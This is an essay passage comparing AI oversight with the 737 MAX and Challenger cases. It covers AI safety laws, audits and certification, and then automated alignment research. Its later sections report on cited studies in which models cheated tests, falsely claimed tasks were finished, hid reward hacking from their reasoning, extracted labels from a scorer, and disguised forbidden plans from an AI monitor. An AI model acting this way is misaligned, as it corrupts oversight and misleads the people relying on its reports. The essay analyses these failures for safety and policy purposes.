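No American company needs a regulator's approval to release an AI model, but certification combines several powers, and AI companies already face some of them. The lack of certification therefore isn't enough to reject the comparison with Boeing, even though so much of what went wrong with the 737 MAX involved the FAA. It also isn't enough to conclude, as a critic of the labs might, that they are worse placed than Boeing was.

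A certifying regulator gives or refuses permission before anyone uses a product. It applies standards that the maker did not write, it can see the maker's internal evidence, and it can withdraw its approval. The FAA has all these powers over airliners. Under its rules, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable," which the agency's guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Boeing has to show the FAA its analyses and tests, and the FAA can ground every aircraft of a given type overnight.

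Some products face only part of the oversight that airliners do. An American company can sell a dietary supplement without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency can act later, but it then has to show that the supplement is unsafe. Western AI law is closer to the rules for supplements than to those for airliners.

### What governments require as of December 2026

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures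 Act* (2026), the three laws are very similar. A developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a written account of how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also send state officials its assessments of those risks and report serious incidents.

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In Illinois and California, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

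None of the three states approves models. Illinois comes closest, because a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement only identifies the company and its contacts, so the filing registers the company and involves no review of the model.

The new requirement in Illinois is a yearly audit. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance and internal controls. The two law firms read the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers the act's obligations in general, while DLA Piper says it covers only the section on safety frameworks. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and the developer must provide all the material the auditor needs. The developer then publishes a redacted report, but no state body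 has an explicit right to read the full version. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The $3 million maximum is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this tier and trivial for the biggest.

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside checking (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under SB 813 the state will certify independent organizations that evaluate AI, and under AB 1405 it will keep a register of AI auditors. California will therefore certify some of the people who check AI models, but not the models themselves. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar idea.

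The European Union's AI Act goes further. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce its risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and examine a model directly, through its software interface or its source code. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can trigger such an examination by alerting the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 percent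 of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Outsiders also set only part of the standard. The act lays down general duties, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting industry and others, but each company that signs it writes its own safety framework.

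China comes closest to requiring approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could sway public opinion. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to register a model before they launch it. The assessment mainly checks the model's output for problems such as forbidden political content, discrimination and private information, and would reveal little about whether a model might deceive its developers. The rules also do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research. In September 2026 China issued a third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, whose earlier editions were guidance. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists it alongside *A Call for Control of Frontier AI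 Models*, which 20 governments and the EU adopted the same month.

### Washington's voluntary system, and an exception

The US executive branch has built a system of voluntary testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On June 2 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory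 licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. The company believed the concern was a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It said a demonstration it had examined revealed only minor, already known software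 flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

After that, Washington returned to voluntary arrangements. In August the White House showed AI companies a framework for vetting models before release, but it planned to keep the details secret and make participation voluntary, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The standard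 for these audits is therefore the designers' own intentions.

Federal officials can still compel a company to hand over evidence once they open an investigation. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their safeguards and recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Subpoenas can obtain material that a company would not volunteer, but the commission issued these only after the incidents had happened.

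| | Permission before release | Standards the maker did not write | Access to internal evidence | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, for airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly through the maker's own staff | Yes |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | Required topics only; each company writes its own framework | Reports from the company | No recall process; fines |
| Illinois | Registration only | Required topics only | For a hired auditor from 2028, but not clearly for the state | No recall process; fines |
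| EU AI Act | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| China | In practice, for public services | Yes, mainly about content | Through the security assessment | Yes, for public services |
| US executive branch | No | A classified test of hacking ability, for volunteers | By consent, or by subpoena in an investigation | Used once, through export controls |

### An audit against a company's own promises

An audit of the kind Illinois requires establishes much less than certification would, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons, but the developer uses a test that is far too easy to pass. An auditor checking compliance would find that the company kept its promise, while a certifier would ask whether the model fell below some limit on dangerous help and would reject the easy test as evidence.

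The histories of the 737 MAX and Challenger suggest that compliance audits are good at finding where practice departs from the documents, but poor at noticing when the written rules have become too permissive. Boeing's hazard analysis listed 0.6 degrees of movement for a system that could command 2.5. A competent compliance audit could have exposed the discrepancy by comparing the document with the software. In the Shuttle program, an auditor in 1985 might have noticed that Marshall was not reporting its launch constraints to Houston as the rules required. But if Vaughan is right that NASA's managers mostly followed NASA's rules, an audit against those rules would have passed most of what they did, including the waivers.

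Laws that require a company to follow its published framework can also encourage weaker promises, because every precise commitment becomes a possible violation and a vague one is safer. Illinois offsets this a little by requiring a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. The developer can still change its standards, but outsiders get a dated record of how far they have changed. Nobody outside NASA had such a record of its standards before the Rogers Commission.

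The main federal proposal also tries to supply an outside standard. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to write a safety framework that meets minimum federal requirements and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also be assessed by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private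 body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, not just whether the developer follows them.

To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan describing its proposed tests and methods to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. The under secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This exception would give an IVO a reason to record the problems it finds. NASA's internal safety staff had much less protection when they raised problems.

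The proposed standard is looser than the oversight system around it. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Aviation rules don't let a manufacturer offset a dangerous flaw with the economic value of the aircraft. Under the bill, a developer could justify a great deal of danger by forecasting enough cures and economic growth, and reasonable assessors could disagree enormously about both the benefits and the risk. There is also a risk that, if developers can choose among several licensed IVOs, each with its own approved methods, the most lenient will win the most business. In an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, developers would hire the IVOs themselves, according to DLA Piper.

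None of this is law. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had passed committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). H.R. 9925 will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of any new AI legislation as unclear.

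### Does the comparison with Boeing and NASA survive?

Under Hesse's test, set out earlier, the comparison depends on whether the labs lack something that helped to cause the original failures. For Challenger, the lack of a certifier cannot be that difference, because NASA had no certifier either and approved its own launches. The fact that no regulator certifies AI models can therefore count only against the comparison with Boeing, the other classic precedent.

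That objection has some merit, because certification shaped Boeing's behavior. The company wanted regulators to treat the MAX as a version of an aircraft they had already approved, so it had reason to present each new feature as a small change. AI labs have no certifier, so they lack this reason to understate what is new about a model, and they often advertise the novelty instead. They also have no employees who sign findings on the government's behalf. But Boeing weakened its own checks before the FAA relied on them, and a company with no regulator could do the same under similar schedule pressure.

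The MAX crashes don't prove that certification is useless. US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from 2009 to 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person, while NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. Rockets are more dangerous than airliners whoever approves them, and pilot training and accident investigation also contributed to the airlines' record. Still, the MAX is famous partly because certified airliners so rarely fail in this way. We can learn little from a famous failure about how many bad designs a regulator stopped or how many a manufacturer never submitted.

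### Who can ground a model?

After the second MAX crash, regulators' power to withdraw approval kept the aircraft on the ground. China grounded it first, many other countries followed, and the FAA acted two days after China. American airlines could not fly the MAX again until the FAA had approved new software and pilot training, which took twenty months. Boeing wanted its aircraft back in service but could not make that decision alone.

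In the United States, the equivalent decision about an AI model usually belongs to its maker. Lau and colleagues report that in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and then announced that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The decision showed restraint, but OpenAI could reverse it whenever it chose. The June directive against Anthropic is the exception, and it shows that the federal government can remove a model within hours. The rest of certification was missing, however, because the models had not failed any published standard and had no public test to pass before they could return. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after a review, but a rival lab could not have learned from the episode which flaw would get its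 own model suspended.

Anthropic argued at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. In October it circulated a draft federal bill to a few congressional offices. According to Lau and colleagues, who drew on Politico's copy, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal court to block a model only if disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to involve a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control, and be big enough to kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53. AI safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that it could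 make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic replied that it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

The burden of proof matters more here than the exact number of deaths. Boeing has to show that an airliner is safe before it flies. Under Anthropic's draft, a company could go ahead with a model unless the government convinced a judge that disaster was near. Thiokol's engineers faced much the same demand the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe. A government department with a few worrying test results about a new model would often be in their position, and if the company had run fewer tests, the department would have less evidence to show the judge.

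Withdrawal also has a technical limit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no authority can recall every copy. Of the four powers, only permission before release reliably helps with those models.

Even requiring permission before release may come too late when AI models are used for AI research. Unlike an aircraft awaiting its certificate, an AI model can help to design its successor. It can start writing code and running experiments inside its own lab months before anyone outside uses it, and errors in that work can enter the successor's safety case. A certifier that examined models only when they went on sale would miss this internal use. The FRONTIER Act at least requires a developer's framework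 to cover the decision whether to use a model internally.

### How much can an auditor see?

The FAA engineer who read Boeing's hazard analysis had legal authority but was working from a wrong number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this kind of weakness visible in advance. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, depending on what the auditors saw and what they had to take on trust.

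At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI generally. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, at which auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company as well as in individual models. Depending on the level, auditors might inspect a model's internal workings, its training records, the company's allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions, and might interview staff.

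At AAL-3, auditors would make fewer assumptions and cover the full range of the company's systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company was deceiving them in any way that mattered. Neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and early pilots to change that.

By this scale, the FAA's review of MCAS was probably close to AAL-1, because its engineers judged the system largely from what Boeing had written about it. AAL-2 might have been enough to catch the error, even without assuming that Boeing was lying, since an auditor who interviewed the software team or compared the file with the latest flight tests would have found the larger figure.

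Most outside assessments of AI fall short even of AAL-1. They rely on public information and products, so they seldom establish exactly how a company ran a test or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer gives outsiders more access than the public has, as OpenAI has with the evaluation nonprofit METR, it usually does so under a private contract whose terms are rarely made public. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors may publish.

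Brundage and colleagues also note that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Each finding should therefore list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Boeing's hazard analysis would have expired the day engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An annual audit like the one in Illinois has no such trigger, although an auditor could write one into the report.

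Some of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that already assess AI models or test other products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they benefit from demand for such work. Their low opinion of current audits is more credible because they are partly judging their own work.

### The case against mandatory audits

The science of evaluating AI models may be too young for compulsory standards. If Anthropic cannot yet say in advance which evaluations will show that its own models are dangerous, a legislature is unlikely to do better. A law could keep requiring tests that researchers would otherwise abandon within months, and companies would then assign scarce staff to passing them. Anthropic could extend its three-month testing deadline once it found that the deadline led to rushed work, but a company can't amend a statute when a test stops being useful.

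A weak audit may also be worse than none if people trust it. Airlines and pilots relied on the MAX's certificate, and few of them would have examined the flight-control software. An AI lab's staff could relax in the same way once an outside firm had signed off on their procedures. Brundage and colleagues list preventing audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise" among their most urgent challenges. They suggest a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, and cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. Both proposals are sensible, but each adds a layer that needs experts, who are scarce and often already work at the labs.

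Giving auditors deep access also creates security risks. An auditor who can study an unreleased model and its safeguards is one more target for thieves, and a careless auditor could leak the methods that the safeguards are meant to block. Accounting firms and companies that test computer security manage similar risks under strict contracts, so these risks seem a better reason to control access tightly, for example by keeping sensitive material on the AI company's premises, than to refuse it altogether.

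Opponents of regulation also point to cost and delay. Trump's June executive order warns against stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Differing state laws add to the burden. The objection is much more persuasive against certification than against the existing audit law, which applies only to companies with at least half a billion dollars in annual revenue and does not make them wait for the auditor before they release anything. Under certification, a slow regulator could hold back a useful model, or a defensive tool that hospitals and banks need against hackers, while less careful developers abroad carried on.

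Certification also carries a political danger, because officials who approve models could reward friendly companies and punish others. In October, while fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny. Whatever the merits of that dispute, a company in this position has good reason to fear a licensing office with broad discretion.

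The fear applies less to audits, because an auditor who only publishes findings cannot suspend anything. It also applies to the informal power the government already has. The government needed no new licensing law to issue the June directive, and Anthropic had no published standard to cite when it objected. A statute with clear criteria and a right of appeal would have constrained the officials who issued the directive as well as Anthropic.

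## What if failed AI research never produces a visible accident?

NASA's engineers doubted the booster joint for nine years, but their doubts changed little until Challenger broke apart. That accident, the last step of the five-step pattern, proved that the checks were inadequate, which nobody could prove conclusively from memos and test results while every Shuttle came home. The Rogers Commission knew which flight had failed and soon knew which joint, so it could trace the decisions about that joint back to the 1977 test. The accident also forced NASA to repair the joint before launching another crew.

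Accidents do all this imperfectly, as the second 737 MAX crash and the loss of Columbia showed. But after an accident, everyone involved at least knows that something went wrong.

Failed AI research may never produce a visible accident. Suppose a lab invents a training method to stop its models from deceiving people. The model becomes honest in the kinds of conversation that the lab's test covers but stays deceptive in others. The test score improves, the researchers report a success, and the developers of the next model rely on the method. This is an undetected failure, an error that causes no event anyone would notice. Each month without an incident then looks like evidence that the method works, just as each safe landing did at NASA.

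The lack of a visible accident does not undermine the comparison with NASA and Boeing under the causal test described earlier. Their accidents came after the checks had weakened, so they cannot have caused the weakening, and the first four steps could happen in an AI lab without an accident following. The lab would lack only the correction at the end, which makes the worry stronger but also harder to test. If critics expect failures to stay hidden, a year without visible accidents neither refutes nor supports their view, so the case has to rest on how the research works.

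### Can honest research still mislead?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues in detail that AI research can fail without ever producing a visible accident. The paper, published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, examines a plan for automating research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Under the plan, human researchers and one generation of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) study how to align the next generation. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough and well founded, the lab puts the new model to work, partly on assessing its own successor.

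Each assessment therefore depends on the ones before it. When the new model will do safety research, the assessors also have to judge whether anyone will be able to check that research well enough to assess the next model.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with agents that do what their developers ask but produce research that is persuasive and wrong, leaving the lab confident in a model it should not trust. These agents resemble the engineers in Vaughan's account of Challenger more than they resemble saboteurs. Bowkis and colleagues set aside two other ways the plan could fail. An agent could already be scheming and sabotage the work, or nobody could find a way to align the next model, in which case the lab would at least know it had failed.

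The argument starts from Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, requires judgement on which experts may disagree.

The lack of a precise definition does little harm by itself. It is hard to write a rule for what counts as a bus in a photograph, but anyone can see whether there is one. The dangerous tasks are those that people misjudge in a consistent direction, because reviewers will keep approving the same mistake, and an AI system that learns from them will learn to make it.

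Safety research has many tasks like this because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. To improve a model's coding, they can give it coding problems and count the correct answers. To test directly whether a powerful model would do serious harm, they would have to give it a real opportunity to do so. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note on the same problem, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to collect. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and readings of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about how the model would behave when it has a real opportunity to do harm.

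Work that looks clear-cut often involves such judgements too. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build a realistic scenario, how to interpret the model's response and what to report. Someone who reads the report may see only the results of those decisions.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this process, because a lab whose assessment is too optimistic may release a dangerous model before anyone corrects the mistake. In their view, an accident may come only once the model is capable enough to make it a catastrophe, when it is too late to learn from it.

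This step is open to dispute. Labs learn a lot from small failures, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend or deceive people clumsily. The argument holds only if models at some point become able to hide their misbehavior and lessons from weaker models stop applying. Nobody knows whether that change would happen suddenly or gradually, with many warnings along the way.

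### Ten good results and one bad conclusion

Undetected errors can enter a safety assessment through individual results or through the way the assessor combines them. For example, an agent might misread an experiment and its reviewer might agree with the misreading. The assessor can also make a mistake when combining results that are each correct within their reported uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this second kind of error with ten papers that all support a model's safety and share a hidden assumption. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how large the error can be.

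Suppose a safe model passes each of ten studies with probability 0.9, and an unsafe model passes each with probability 0.45. Before the studies, the assessor thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model is twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten passes multiply the odds by 1,024, which lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent.

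Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, for example that the model cannot tell when someone is testing it. In that case, an unsafe model behaves well in every study and passes each one with probability 0.9, the same as a safe model.

- A safe model passes all ten studies with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.349.
- An unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.2 × 0.9^10 + 0.8 × 0.45^10, or about 0.070.
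- After ten passes, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.349), or about 17 percent.

The assessor who treated the studies as independent was too optimistic by a factor of about 170. More studies of the same kind would barely help.

| Studies passed | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance the model is unsafe, with a 20 percent chance of a shared false assumption |
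|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

If all the studies depend on the shared assumption, the chance that the model is unsafe can never fall below about 17 percent, however many studies it passes. Passing one more study that does not depend on the assumption, with the same pass rates, would cut that chance to 9 percent. This is a good reason to define verification as checking by a method separate from the work.

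The 20 percent is only an illustration, and a real assessor would struggle to estimate the figure. But even a 1 percent chance of a shared false assumption leaves about a 1.1 percent chance that the model is unsafe, eleven times the figure for independent studies. With the 20 percent figure, the chance that the model is unsafe would rise from 17 percent to 29 if the false assumption made every study certain to pass, for safe and unsafe models alike. It would rise because working tests would sometimes fail even a safe model, so a perfect record would be some evidence that the tests were broken.

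Connections between studies are harder to find in practice than in this example. Agents share training data and methods, the people who review them share biases, and whole research programs share concepts. The connections can also change. Suppose many papers assume that a model cannot deliberately influence its own training. If a new model learns to do so, all those papers become unreliable at once.

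If an assessor simplifies the problem by relying on a few key papers, and an AI agent selects them, the assessor has to trust the agent's view of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues note that engineers who write safety cases already map dependencies of this kind with networks of conditional probabilities. These maps help with the connections that people know about, but the damage in the calculation above came from one that the assessor had missed.

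### Would AI systems' mistakes be harder to find than people's?

Human researchers also misread experiments and share false assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI systems' errors to be harder to spot.

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. This optimization pressure discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Finding no mistakes in an agent's paper may therefore tell a reviewer less about whether it is sound than finding none in a paper by a human colleague, who has not been trained as intensively to please reviewers.

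Agents may also make alien mistakes, which people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could read the name and realize it was being tested. An automated scan can catch that mistake once someone has thought of it, but a subtler leak would be harder to find. For example, models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from small clues in the style, so a model might identify a test because another AI had written it.

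A third reason is that errors in AI research may be more correlated. A thousand copies of one model have the same blind spots, whether they are writing papers or checking them, whereas the people in a university department have different training and rivalries. A fourth reason is the volume of research. A larger body of evidence has more room for hidden connections, and reviewers have less time for each paper.

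The last of the five, and the most speculative, is that future alignment methods may depend on arguments that no person can follow. Human reviewers could not find the errors in such an argument even with unlimited time, but they would presumably notice that they did not understand it and could refuse to rely on it.

The paper reports no experiment that compares how often reviewers miss human and AI errors, but it cites evidence that models produce false results under pressure. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. Both figures count errors that somebody caught, so they are of little use for estimating how many go unnoticed.

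### A training run that hid its own symptoms

An accidental experiment at Google provides better evidence about optimization pressure. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. One common form is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes at length.

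During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining when it was increasing.

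Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The Shuttle's leak test also backfired, but the joints it damaged came back with burn marks, whereas Google's penalty reduced the evidence developers would normally look for.

This was one small run, and the model never became part of a product. Google discovered the problem by comparing what the model wrote with what it did, which is fairly easy on a coding task. But when an agent judges that a new model is probably safe, there may be no finished solution to compare with its reasoning. The run therefore supports the claim that training can hide errors from a reviewer, but it does not establish that the errors stay hidden from someone who also checks other evidence.

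### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

Many alignment failures, however, already show up on tests. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" but points to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and automated audits that measure common failures such as deception and flattery. Its researchers have published two studies in which Claude models did alignment research largely by themselves, with success judged by a score.

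*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the agents have to find a way to train a stronger model from those labels. The score is the fraction of the gap that the stronger model closes between the weak model's performance (0) and the performance it would reach if trained on correct labels (1).

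Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chat replies, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum.

The researchers then tried the agents' best method on new kinds of problem. According to Anthropic, it scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. A second method worked on math but failed on coding. A third, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, gained only half a point when the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not drawn enough information out of the larger model. A good score in the original test did not reliably predict results at full scale.

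The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, they used the fact that the most common answer was often right, so they could do without the weak teacher. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which worked. Some extracted the correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest. When the researchers patched one weakness, the agents found new ones. On math and coding, some of these shortcuts also passed the test on unfamiliar data that the researchers had included to expose them.

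The second study, from August, had much stronger safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and a willingness to help with harmful requests. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to retrain a small model to score better on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that the researchers had held back another benchmark. They had to describe each method in writing before seeing its result, and a separate AI monitor checked their code for cheating.

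The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the team selected for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and grades the responses. A method that had only learned the format of the benchmarks would probably have failed at least one of these tests.

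Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures the ideas covered. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The researchers sensibly do not treat this as a direct comparison.

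A review after the runs flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had rerun the same model to get a better score by luck. In others it copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would not recognize it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became the method the study reports. But the agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

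One of the study's checks was weak. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests were so small that a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before they would notice. The chosen method passed this check for all ten failures, but it lowered the instruction-following score every time, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is much harder to explain all ten that way, even allowing for the fact that some of the ten used the same base model. A list of ten passes would have hidden this pattern, but Chen and colleagues report it openly and say that the check can rule out a collapse in general abilities but not a smaller decline.

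The study includes an early trial of the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, which is to have one model help align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 percent on the Petri audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet's result is impressive for an automated process that used about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, which had been an independent test in the main experiments, so the result is weaker evidence that the improvement extends beyond the audit.

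### How much safety research can experiments check?

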